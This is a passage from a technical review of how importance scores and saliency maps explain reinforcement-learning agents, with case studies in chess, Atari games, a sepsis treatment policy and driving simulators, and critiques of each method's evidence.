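$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

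The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Puri and colleagues also tried using each part alone and combining the parts with the average, geometric mean or minimum. The harmonic mean agreed best with chess experts.

The formula has two weaknesses. It makes sense only when Δp is positive, so it cannot describe a feature that lowered the chosen action's share. It also depends on the units of the action values. If the better of two moves leads by one pawn, its share is 73% when the engine counts in pawns and almost 100% when it counts in hundredths of a pawn, as chess engines usually do.

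### Bishop to b6

Puri and colleagues introduce SARFA with a position in which White moves a bishop to b6 (Bb6). There it attacks a black rook on a5 and the black queen on c7, and a white knight on a4 protects it. The white queen on d1 plays no part in the move, and they argue that the black pawn on c6 doesn't either. Removing that pawn makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive but leaves Bb6 as good as before.

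This example uses invented values to show what scores these pieces get. Suppose Bb6 is worth 4 pawns and each of twenty other moves is worth 0. V is the value of the best move.

| Piece removed | Value of Bb6 | Value of other moves | Score from V | Score from Q | Score from all probabilities | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | 4 → −5 | 0 → −9 | 40.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| White knight | 4 → −4 | 0 → −3 | 24.5 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
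| Black pawn | 4 → 4 | Bb4: 0 → 4, rest unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The scores from V and Q both rank the queen first, ahead of the knight that makes the move possible. But Bb6 still leads the alternatives by 4 without the queen, so the queen cannot explain why White preferred it. The score from all the probabilities gives the queen no weight, but it gives the pawn half as much as the knight, because removing the pawn makes Bb4 as likely as Bb6. If this score used raw action values, as Greydanus and colleagues use raw scores, it would also rank the queen first.

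SARFA ranks the knight first and gives the queen a score of zero, but it still gives the pawn 0.34. Removing the pawn cuts the share of Bb6 from 73% to 43%, and the relevance term K lowers the resulting score only from 0.47 to 0.34. With twenty equally good alternatives, K cannot fall below 0.25, so it can reduce an irrelevant feature's score but not bring it to zero.

Whether the pawn should get a score depends on what the score is meant to explain. The pawn doesn't help Bb6 succeed, but it is a reason to play Bb6 instead of Bb4, and a player who had considered both moves might want to know that.

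### One position, several moves

Explaining several moves in the same position shows more directly what averaging over actions loses. Puri and colleagues did this for the three best moves in one chess position. Only the map for the queen move Qd4 marked the pawn on g7, which the queen would protect from d4. A single map averaged over the three moves would show the pawn as moderately important, which is wrong for each of them.

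*TDHook* (2025), which describes a software package for inspecting neural networks, compares saliency maps for the best move and the predicted chance of winning in a chess network trained in the style of AlphaZero. The maps use gradients, which measure how much an output changes per tiny change in the input. The map for the best move gave positive scores to a rook and a bishop. The map for the chance of winning also gave a high score to the opposing queen, which a knight could capture. The researchers chose the individual positions, so the examples show that the maps can differ but not how often they do.

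### Forty players and a hundred puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people find the right move. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
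| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The text of the paper does not match this table. It describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better" than no map, but players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took 25 seconds longer. The introduction reports that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and reduces time by 31% compared with existing approaches. In the table, players with SARFA's maps were 32 percentage points more accurate than players with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues but took only 6% less time.

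The paper gives no margins of error. If every player tried every puzzle and the attempts were split equally among the conditions, each condition had about 150 attempts. Chance alone would then typically shift the difference between two conditions by 5 or 6 points, so SARFA's lead of 16 points over no map is probably real. The other maps lowered performance by more than 16 points. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the tactic.

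However, the study measured how well a map works as a hint. A map of the pieces involved in the winning move helps a player find that move even if the engine chose it for some other reason.

The researchers also built a dataset of 100 puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA separated the marked pieces from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and did better than both earlier scores. The area stayed at 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from every position. Huber and colleagues point out that this dataset tests whether the maps agree with human reasoning, not whether they are faithful to the agent's reasoning.

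### Changing only the formula

Huber and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of averaging over actions. They trained agents on four Atari games with a method that learns action values, then tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, working back from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. A faithful map should change a great deal as soon as the output layer is random, because that layer produces the decision.

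Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little at that step. To find out why, Huber and colleagues altered the method in two ways. Painting patches black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all the actions made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. The researchers think that the sum over all actions picks up a general rise in disorder in the output layer, which occurs whatever the network has learned.

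This is strong evidence against using the all-action sum to explain one decision, but it does not show that the new maps mark the right pixels. To test that, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test, which starts with a fully obscured frame and uncovers about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, most salient first. A better map makes the agent's output for its original action rise sooner. They ran the test on 1,000 states per game, measuring either the action value or the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's average. The table gives the average scores for the advantage with hidden pixels blacked out. Occlusion covers patches of the frame and measures how the chosen action's value changes, much as Iyer and colleagues do with objects.

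| Game | SARFA | Occlusion | Greydanus and colleagues | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best of these in every game, although one version of LIME beat it in Breakout. For the action value, which includes the value of the state, occlusion did much better than SARFA in Pac-Man (3.08 against 0.83) and Frostbite (5.65 against 1.53). Consistent with this, every other method regularly marked the on-screen score, which indicates how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did.

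Part of SARFA's lead in the table comes from the colour used to hide pixels. SARFA and occlusion made their maps with black patches, and the test also hid pixels in black, while Greydanus and colleagues' method used blur. When the test used random colours instead, SARFA did worse than a random map in all four games. In a fairer comparison, SARFA used the same kind of blur as Greydanus and colleagues' method, and the test used random colours. SARFA then scored 1.12 in Pac-Man against −0.03 for the other method, 0.73 against 0.38 in Frostbite, and 1.02 against 0.83 in Space Invaders. Following one action therefore still gives an advantage, but it is small in Space Invaders, where a random map scored 0.89.

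It is also unclear which formula the benchmark tested, because its appendix defines K as the divergence itself instead of 1/(1 + D_KL). That definition would reward the changes that SARFA should penalise, but it may only be an error in the write-up.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found less difference between the scores in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. They used each map as a mask, keeping the salient parts of the frame and hiding the rest, and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. With SARFA's maps, it did so in 17% of cases in Super Mario Bros., 28% in Enduro, 45% in Seaquest and 42% in Ms. Pac-Man. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues gave nearly the same results (17%, 27%, 45% and 46%). VisionMask, a network that Zuo and colleagues trained to produce masks, reached 91% to 98%.

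VisionMask had an advantage because its training rewarded masks that preserve the action. The low figures for the other two methods may reflect how the test uses their scores, which were meant to rank pixels, not to measure how much of each pixel to keep. Zuo and colleagues suggest that these maps included almost the whole frame, but if so, the agent should have behaved almost normally. When the researchers used only the order of the pixels and deleted or inserted the top quarter, SARFA did better than the method of Greydanus and colleagues in all four games, by margins that ranged from slight to clear.

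### Stockfish and missing pieces

All the numerical results on chess come from Stockfish 10, a program that searches ahead and rates positions by hand-written rules and was not trained by reinforcement learning. Puri and colleagues reply that SARFA needs only action values, from any source, and they show example maps for reinforcement-learning agents in Go, chess and Atari games.

The reply shows that the method runs on learned agents, but not that it is equally accurate on them. Stockfish calculates the same tactics that an expert sees, so the experts' list of pieces is a reasonable standard for judging its saliency maps. A learned policy may have habits that no expert would guess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies Leela, a chess network that works out future moves internally, and finds that learned preferences can override the result. In such cases, a map that marked the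 tactically important pieces would match the experts' list but misrepresent why the network chose its move.

Puri and colleagues never remove a king, but removing other pieces may also produce positions that could not arise in play. They remove only one piece at a time, so if two pieces guard b6, removing either one leaves the bishop safe and neither gets a high saliency score, as with the robot's camera and bumper. Because SARFA only removes pieces, it cannot show that an empty square matters.

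Empty squares do affect the move choice of at least one chess network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) overwrites what Leela has computed about a single square and measures how the odds of the correct move change. Overwriting squares that pieces reach only on the fifth move of the solution had a noticeable effect in most of the puzzle sets with solutions of that length, and the seventh move seemed close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. Many of the squares reached this late are empty when the network chooses its move.

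Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, justifies removing pieces by noting that chess authors have long told players to imagine the board without a piece to see what it contributes. His method removes many combinations of pieces and computes Shapley values for Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning. In one position, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributed 0.32 to Black's side, while a freer white rook contributed 0.56 to White's. If a removal produces an illegal position, the program gives the turn to the other player, and if the position is still illegal, it counts it as a draw.

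Testing combinations solves the problem of the two guards, but it makes the engine evaluate positions even further from the actual game. Spinnato concedes that many of these positions could not be reached and that a piece's value is not the change its removal would cause. His method also explains the evaluation of a position rather than the choice of a move, so it would give the idle queen on d1 a large value. Teachers may well find that useful, since the queen affects who is winning.

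### Moving the bricks

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) challenged the conclusions people draw from saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game instead of the pixels. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and saliency maps often highlight the area around a gap in the wall. The natural interpretation is that the agent aims at gaps, in which case the highlighted area should move with the wall when the whole wall is shifted sideways. Instead, the gap became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right.

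The other tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. Nearby enemies seemed more salient to people watching the maps, but distance and saliency had no consistent relation across 1,000 frames. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. The displayed score was also salient, so the researchers froze it, ran it backwards, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the agent's results to different degrees, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same.

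These results count against people's interpretations of the maps more than against the maps themselves. If a network responds to a gap on one side of the wall but ignores one on the other, a map that fades when the gap moves to the ignored side is correct. In Amidar, scrambling the score did harm the agent's performance, so the maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but they could not show which changes to it would do harm. Mapping a single action does not avoid the problem either, because the three kinds of map tested included the object maps of Iyer and colleagues, which do this. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test with experiments on the game.

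### Same reward, different steering

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to action-level explanation itself in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. Most methods look for the parts of an image that make the agent choose the same action. But an agent learns in order to collect reward, and different actions can earn the same reward. If a car avoids a collision equally well by steering left by 0.12 or 0.15, explaining the exact figure may bring in details irrelevant to safety. Yang and colleagues therefore train a network to mask the image so that the agent's reward, rather than its action, stays the same.

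The researchers compared the two approaches in Duckietown, a driving simulator. Matching actions marked the white lines on both sides of the road and the yellow line in the middle. Matching rewards usually marked only the right-hand white line. The agent drove about as well as before when they deleted the yellow line, but much worse when they deleted the right-hand line. They also trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line. Matching actions still marked the yellow line for this agent, which they take as proof that the method marks irrelevant features.

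That last step is less conclusive than it seems, because a network can react to an object it never met in training. The yellow line also affected steering, since masked images reproduced the agent's actions less closely without it and more closely when the researchers added two extra lines. In the framework of Beechey and colleagues, the disagreement is between explaining behaviour and explaining outcome. The yellow line is needed to explain why the car steered by 0.15, but not what keeps it on the road.

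In Atari games, which have only a few distinct actions, it made little difference whether the masks were trained to match rewards or actions. Agents that saw only the masked image scored 2,802 with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching in Enduro, and 738 and 740 in Space Invaders. Matching the reward of a single step would also be almost useless to a chess player, because nearly every move earns zero until the game ends. Yang and colleagues offer a multi-step version, and they accept that matching actions helps people predict what the agent will do.

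### Rebuilding the action from its explanation

A good explanation of an action should let someone work out which action it was. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a test that needs no human judge:

1. For each feature, compute its importance for every available action and pick the action it supports most. Food to the north of Pac-Man would probably support going north, and a ghost there would support going south.
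2. Keep the features that the agent could soon interact with, or give them more weight.
3. Let the features vote, and take the winning action as the reconstruction.

A metric called agreement then measures how well the reconstructions match what the agent does. The method uses importances for all the actions but keeps them separate until the vote. Chen and colleagues argue that this explains why the agent did not do something else, which a map for the chosen action does not explain. In their Atari experiments, methods that perturb the input, including SARFA, reconstructed actions much better than gradients did, and better than earlier work based on a network's attention weights.

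High agreement does not prove faithfulness, because the second step relies on the researchers' knowledge of the game. They added it after finding that distant food and ghosts sometimes had very high importance, which players would find unconvincing. But a network may respond to distant ghosts, and discarding them could hide a fault. The simplest version also gives each feature one vote regardless of its importance, so three pellets can outvote a ghost.

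### Recent work

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most researchers still use saliency maps much as Atrey and colleagues described, producing a few maps for one agent and interpreting them by eye. One exception it cites is a 2021 study in which the saliency of Atari agents moved closer to where human players look as the agents trained and improved.

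*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tests explanations against changes in behaviour, using models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers disturbed the images in three ways and compared the change in each saliency map with the error in the resulting action. For their own method, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72. Atrey and colleagues had found correlations of only 0.04 to 0.27 between changes in saliency and changes in reward, but reward is harder to match because it depends on many actions in a row. A map that changes along with the action may still mark the wrong part of the image.

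*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests written explanations instead of saliency maps. A language model uses explanation tools to explain the decisions of an agent in Crafter, a simple survival game. Over 41 scenarios, its first drafts scored 0.18 for faithfulness. The score stayed at 0.18 when the model was asked to reflect on the draft and rose to 0.40 when the draft was verified. Verification clearly helps, but 0.40 is low for an explanation that someone might rely on.

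The evidence favours explaining a single move with scores based on the chosen action rather than scores summed over all actions. The most direct support is still the formula change Huber and colleagues made in 2021. No method in their benchmark did well on every version of the insertion test, so an analyst using SARFA should repeat the map with a second kind of perturbation, then test the main conclusion drawn from it by changing the game itself.

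## What importance scores revealed in medical and game-playing policies

A whole-policy score can reveal a fault that performance figures don't show. Gross found one in a sepsis treatment policy. The policy kept simulated patients alive as often as any policy could, but the feature that most influenced its choices was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours.

### A policy that follows the last dose

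The study uses ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that condenses about 17,000 intensive-care records into 716 typical conditions. Each condition is the average of a cluster of similar records and has 47 features, including age, blood pressure, blood chemistry, severity scores and recent doses. At each step the policy chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

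The benchmark lists the probability of every change from one condition to another, so a program called a model checker can calculate the survival rate exactly. The best possible policy saves 87.5% of patients and the worst saves 63.3%. Gross trained a neural network to imitate the best policy, then continued with 25,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a safety layer replaced any suboptimal treatment with an optimal one. The finished policy also saved 87.5%, so nobody could have detected a problem from its reward.

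Feature pruning and permutation ranking both identified the previous fluid dose as the policy's most important input. When the model checker recalculated survival with each input pruned in turn, survival fell furthest without the previous fluid dose. Permutation ranking, applied to each state separately, put the same feature first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may just continue or adjust whatever the patient last received, and that it could fail for patients whose past doses do not match their condition in the usual way.

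Unlike permutation, pruning measures a feature's effect on survival, so it misses any feature that only switches the policy between equally good treatments. Pruning a feature can also lower survival by at most 24.2 percentage points, because no policy saves fewer than 63.3% of patients. Cutting an input has the same effect as feeding the network a zero. In ordinary units, zero is a normal fluid dose but an impossible age for an adult patient, while in standardised units it is the average value. The sizes of the pruning scores therefore depend partly on how the inputs are scaled. Permutation avoids this problem because it uses only values that occur in the benchmark.

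The study's claim that the policy relies "almost entirely" on past doses goes beyond this evidence. Both tests change one feature at a time, and many of the other 46 features overlap, as low blood pressure does with a high organ-failure score. Overlapping measurements can substitute for each other, like the robot's camera and bumper, so each can look unimportant when tested alone. Shuffling all the measurements of the patient's condition together, while leaving the doses unchanged, would show whether the policy relies on those measurements.

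There is also a less alarming explanation for the ranking. The policy that the network first imitated was a list of treatments for 716 numbered conditions and did not use the features. To copy it, the network only had to distinguish the conditions, and the previous fluid dose may have been a convenient way to do so. That would still be a weakness, because a new patient's previous dose might match the wrong condition, but it differs from a tendency to repeat doses. Plotting the chosen fluid level against the previous dose would help show which explanation is right, because a tendency to repeat doses should produce a fairly smooth line, while using the dose to identify conditions should produce an irregular one.

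### Which treatments the finding covers

The 93.4% is a share of all states, regardless of which treatment the policy chooses. A feature other than the previous fluid dose ranked first in the remaining 6.6%. Gross also reports how many states receive each of the main treatments. If a treatment's share of all states is q, the previous dose ranks first in at least 1 − 0.066/q of the states with that treatment, by the same reasoning as the earlier limit on a feature's importance for one action.

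| Treatment | Share of states | Previous fluid dose ranks first in at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 79.6% |
| Maximum fluid, no vasopressor | 20.4% | 67.6% |
| Second-highest fluid, no vasopressor | 14.9% | 55.7% |
| Maximum fluid and vasopressor | 2.8% | 0% |

The finding holds for the three most common treatments but may not hold for the most aggressive one, the maximum of both drugs. Even if blood pressure ranked first in every state where the policy prescribes that treatment, the overall figure would still be 93.4%.

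Each action also combines two decisions, and the permutation test does not distinguish a change in fluid level from a newly started vasopressor. The last fluid dose plausibly influences the next one, but that would reveal little about vasopressor decisions. Suppose that shuffling the fluid dose changes the fluid level in 60% of states and the vasopressor level in 5%, while shuffling blood pressure changes them in 20% and 30%. Shuffling the fluid dose then changes the action in at least 60% of states, and shuffling blood pressure does so in at most 50%. The fluid dose therefore ranks first overall, even though shuffling blood pressure changes the vasopressor level six times as often. An analyst could use the same shuffles to count changes for each drug separately.

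The model checker can also analyze whole courses of treatment. According to Gross, 21.6% of patients survive without the policy ever treating them, 54.1% receive maximum fluid without a vasopressor at some point, and 10.3% at some point receive the maximum of both. The policy chooses this last treatment in only 2.8% of states, so a treatment's share of states can be a misleading guide to how many patients receive it.

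A similar query combines the courses of treatment with the importance ranking. The probability that a patient reaches a state where the previous fluid dose ranks first is 1.0. This is a weak result, because the patient needs to reach only one such state and 93.4% of states qualify. A stricter query would compute the probability that the previous dose ranks first at every step until the patient survives or dies. Since the tool can label states by both treatment and most important feature, it could also calculate how often patients receive the maximum of both drugs when a feature other than the previous fluid dose ranks first, which would come close to a per-action summary.

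### Earlier rankings for treatment policies

The 25 treatments come from the AI Clinician, an earlier system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained on intensive-care records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Its policy was a table with one treatment for each of 750 clusters of patients. The table's only input was the cluster number, so the researchers could not measure the importance of blood pressure or age by shuffling their values. Instead, they trained a random forest as a surrogate to predict the treatments from the patients' data, and ranked the variables by their importance to the forest. They concluded that the policy relied mainly on "sensible clinical and biological parameters".

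It is unclear whether Komorowski and colleagues scored fluids and vasopressors separately. Their article describes the importances as predicting "the administration of both medications", which could mean one ranking for each drug or one for both. Separate rankings would have been valuable because the policy and the doctors disagreed most consistently about vasopressors. Patients in the test data received them 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Explaining that gap would have required knowing which features led the policy to give a vasopressor when a doctor did not.

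*Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. It fits one random forest to the doctors' treatments and another to the policy's. Six variables are among the ten most important for both: heart rhythm, white blood cell count, urine output, platelet count, level of consciousness and age. The other four are weight, ionised calcium and two measures of kidney function for the doctors, and haemoglobin, albumin, clotting time and an enzyme that indicates tissue damage for the policy.

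Almost any ranking of hospital measurements would look sensible, even one from a policy that used the right measurements in the wrong direction. Comparing the doctors' ranking with the policy's is more useful because it suggests where to look for disagreements. But each forest has one ranking for all treatments, so a cardiologist could not tell which prescriptions the policy bases on albumin and the doctors do not.

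Another way to study a feature's effect is to train a new policy without it. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* trains policies on several sets of features, including one without laboratory values and one with only heart and lung measurements, and charts how often each policy chooses each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Doctors gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time and neither drug about 25% of the time. Every trained policy chose to give neither drug less often than doctors did. Unlike the random-forest rankings, these charts keep the treatments separate. However, two policies can prescribe a drug equally often but to different patients, so similar charts do not prove that the missing features were unimportant.

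### Sixteen features without names

Unlike the medical features, the features for Atari games have no names. Qian and colleagues used a neural network to compress four frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers, which became the features.

Even if the chart of mean absolute SHAP values for Ms. Pac-Man ranks the features correctly, nobody knows what feature 13 is. Explanations of single decisions have the same problem. In one example, a decision tree that imitates the agent chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The rule is reliable, since about 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that meet these conditions have the same action. A language model then puts the rule into prose, but the result only describes some numbers as above their thresholds and others as below, so a player can't learn from it whether the agent noticed a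 ghost.

Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation and plan to use vision-language models to produce named features. An analyst could also edit the game to find out what a feature responds to. If feature 13 changes whenever a ghost disappears and hardly ever otherwise, "ghost nearby" is a reasonable name for it.

The three agents in Ms. Pac-Man learned by the standard algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO. The A2C agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, which is why its SHAP values were close to zero. In Road Runner, a chase game, the A2C agent chose action 4 in all 278,159 states. Logistic regression needs at least two different actions, so the researchers could not fit it to either A2C agent.

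They describe these results as uninformative, which is true for comparing the surrogates. But a flat chart is important to someone auditing the agent, because it shows that nothing on the screen affects what the agent does in the states it visits. Counting the actions would reveal this sooner. The chart also doesn't show how close the agent came to choosing differently. The agent's probability of taking action 8 could range from 51% to 99%, and SHAP values for that probability would show which features change it.

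### Copies and originals

Saulières counts 34 papers that explain a policy through a surrogate, 17 of which use decision trees. Qian and colleagues compare trees with logistic and linear regression by letting each surrogate play in place of the agent. They use the two Atari games and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. The table shows the surrogates' returns as a percentage of the original agent's.

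| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

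Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, which causes the same problem as averaging action numbers. In Lunar Lander, the main engine (2) lies halfway between the left engine (1) and the right engine (3), so a prediction midway between left and right becomes the main engine. Such mistakes are more frequent in Road Runner because it has 18 actions.

The last row also shows that a high return does not make a surrogate a good explanation. Logistic regression earned nearly twice the DQN agent's return but chose the same action in only 73.0% of states. The tree agreed with the agent more often, in 78.0% of states, but earned less than half as much. The researchers treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary, which makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent with something simpler. Agreement should come first when the goal is to understand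 the agent, because a surrogate that earns nearly twice as much is clearly behaving differently.

Even a faithful surrogate can be hard to read. The trees printed in the paper have at most three levels of splits, but the returns in the table are for the full trees. A printed tree is therefore a simplified version of the surrogate, which itself only approximates the policy.

### One lander, two decisions

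The features in Lunar Lander have plain meanings: position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. Vertical velocity had the highest mean absolute SHAP value for all three agents, which is reasonable for a task that consists mostly of controlling a descent. Logistic regression gives a more detailed picture because it has a separate equation for each action. These are four of the features in the equations for the PPO agent:

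| Feature | Do nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical velocity | 37.1 | 14.7 | −61.9 | 10.1 |
| Horizontal velocity | −3.27 | 18.3 | 5.91 | −20.9 |
| Tilt | −4.07 | −41.9 | 3.86 | 42.1 |
| Rotation | −3.52 | −32.9 | −7.75 | 44.2 |

For the main engine, vertical velocity has by far the largest coefficient. For the side engines, tilt and rotation have the largest coefficients. Each row sums to zero apart from rounding, so adding the coefficients across actions would hide every feature's importance, as it does with Shapley values.

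The ranking seems to change with the action, but the coefficients alone do not prove it, because each measures the effect of one unit and the features have different units. Vertical velocity would matter more than tilt for the left engine if velocity varied at least 2.9 times as much. In the three landing states that Qian and colleagues work through, vertical velocity is between 5 and 41 times as large as tilt.

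Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value in a particular state removes the units. In one of the three states, the lander is descending to the right of the pad and drifting left. The surrogate gives the left engine a probability of 38%, the right engine 31% and the main engine 28%. Subtracting one equation from another shows how much each feature favours the left engine over each alternative. Positive numbers favour the left engine:

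| Feature | Left rather than right | Left rather than main |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical velocity | −0.9 | −15.7 |
| Altitude | +3.9 | +10.7 |
| Horizontal velocity | −7.2 | −2.3 |
| Horizontal position | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| Rotation | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| Tilt | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Constant | −2.6 | +3.7 |
| Total | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Vertical velocity has the most influence on the choice between the left and main engines. In the choice between left and right, it ranks fifth out of six features, and horizontal velocity ranks first. An engineer who used only the SHAP chart to find out why the lander fired its left engine rather than its right one would start with the wrong feature. Because the lander is almost upright, tilt hardly matters in either choice, even though its coefficients made it seem important.

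The numbers come from one state and describe the surrogate, not the agent's own network. They are also relative to a baseline of zero for each feature, which for altitude means ground level. Using an average state as the baseline would change the sizes and probably shrink the figure for altitude. The contrast for vertical velocity would probably remain in most cases, since its coefficient is 76.6 in one comparison and 4.6 in the other.

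A decision tree provides two kinds of explanation. Its overall importance score for a feature adds up how well the splits on that feature separate the actions, giving more weight to splits that many states reach. Like the SHAP chart, this score is an average over all actions. The path through the tree explains a single decision. For a lander falling at a speed of 0.58, the printed tree checks that vertical velocity is at most −0.05, rotation is at most 0.02 and vertical velocity is at most −0.1, and then fires the main engine. The third check makes the first redundant, leaving one condition on each of two features. The path is easier to read than four equations, but it doesn't show how strongly each feature counts or what would have favoured another engine.

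### Looking for features that mislead

A high importance score does not show whether an agent is right to depend on a feature. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, look for causal confusion, which occurs when an agent relies on a correlation that does not hold everywhere. For example, a medical system might learn that arm pain goes with heart attacks and then recommend emergency care for a patient with a minor arm injury. Their method has four steps:

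1. Find critical states, which are those that the agent values more highly than any state it could reach next. These usually occur just before a large reward.
2. Train an additional network that learns a separate policy for each of several sets of features, by hiding different features in different episodes.
3. In each critical state, force one feature to take a new value. Keep only the altered states that the agent met at most once in its recorded runs.
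4. Let the original policy and the additional ones act from each altered state. If the original does much worse than a policy that cannot see a certain feature, flag the state.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because an altered state may be too difficult for all the policies. When they all fail, the method does not count the failure against the original policy.

The researchers first tested the method on a taxi that collects a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid. They added a description of the passenger that usually predicts the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the taxi would learn to use the description instead. They applied the method to 16 critical states, with an average of 8.8 altered versions of each, and it flagged four. In all four, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. The method flagged no pick-ups, because the destination does not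 matter yet.

In the second test, a car approaches a traffic light behind another vehicle. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the colour of the light during training, so the car learned to copy the vehicle in front. The method found two critical states and flagged one, in a version where the other vehicle drives through a red light and the car follows. The car needs to see the other vehicle to avoid a collision, so the researchers retrained the car to ignore that vehicle's behaviour only at a red light. They corrected the taxi in a similar way, and the method then flagged nothing in either test.

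These tests favour the method, since the researchers planted the faults and chose which sets of features to try, using four of the 32 possible sets for the taxi and three of the 64 for the car. An ordinary permutation score would probably also have exposed both faults. The taxi had learned to ignore the destination and the car had learned to ignore the light, so these features would have scored close to zero even though the tasks clearly depend on them. Gajcin and Dusparic's method adds information about where a fault does harm. It shows that the taxi's fault matters when it drops someone off but not when it picks them up.

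The choice of critical states limits what the method can find. Just before a possible collision, a car can usually reach a better state by braking, so the present state is not a peak in value and the method skips it. A driving agent's most dangerous behavior may well occur in such states.

A similar test would show how much harm the sepsis policy's dependence on past doses could do. An analyst would give the policy a false previous fluid dose without changing the patient's actual condition, and the model checker would calculate how many patients still survive. Pruning is a crude version of this test because it supplies the same value for every patient. Gross mentions that the software can already alter a policy's observations in this way. Repeating the calculation with different false doses and recording which treatments change would also show whether the dependence affects vasopressors or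 only fluids.

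## What people learn from each kind of explanation

User studies ask people to predict an agent's next action, compare two agents, name an agent's goal or say how much they trust it. These studies test whether an explanation is useful to its readers, not whether it is faithful. People may trust a clear explanation that misdescribes the agent's network more than a complicated one that is accurate. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests for explanation methods, warns that relying too heavily on human judges can reward persuasiveness over transparency.

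Most of these studies compare "local" explanations of single decisions with "global" explanations of a whole policy. The global explanations are usually video clips or decision trees, and hardly any of the studies compare one chart of feature importance with another. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether to use whole-policy or per-action importance scores.

### Early studies of saliency maps

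Greydanus and colleagues found that saliency maps helped people notice a fault planted in a Breakout agent. They showed people videos of two agents, one of which had learned to rely on hint pixels that appeared as green dots. From the videos alone, 67.7% of respondents thought this agent mainly used the ball. After seeing saliency maps, 67.7% said it used the hint pixels.

Saliency maps helped people less with prediction. Iyer and colleagues found that people predicted Pac-Man's moves equally well from object saliency maps and from plain screenshots. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found something similar for image classifiers in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The maps taught people about some features that the classifier responded to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images.

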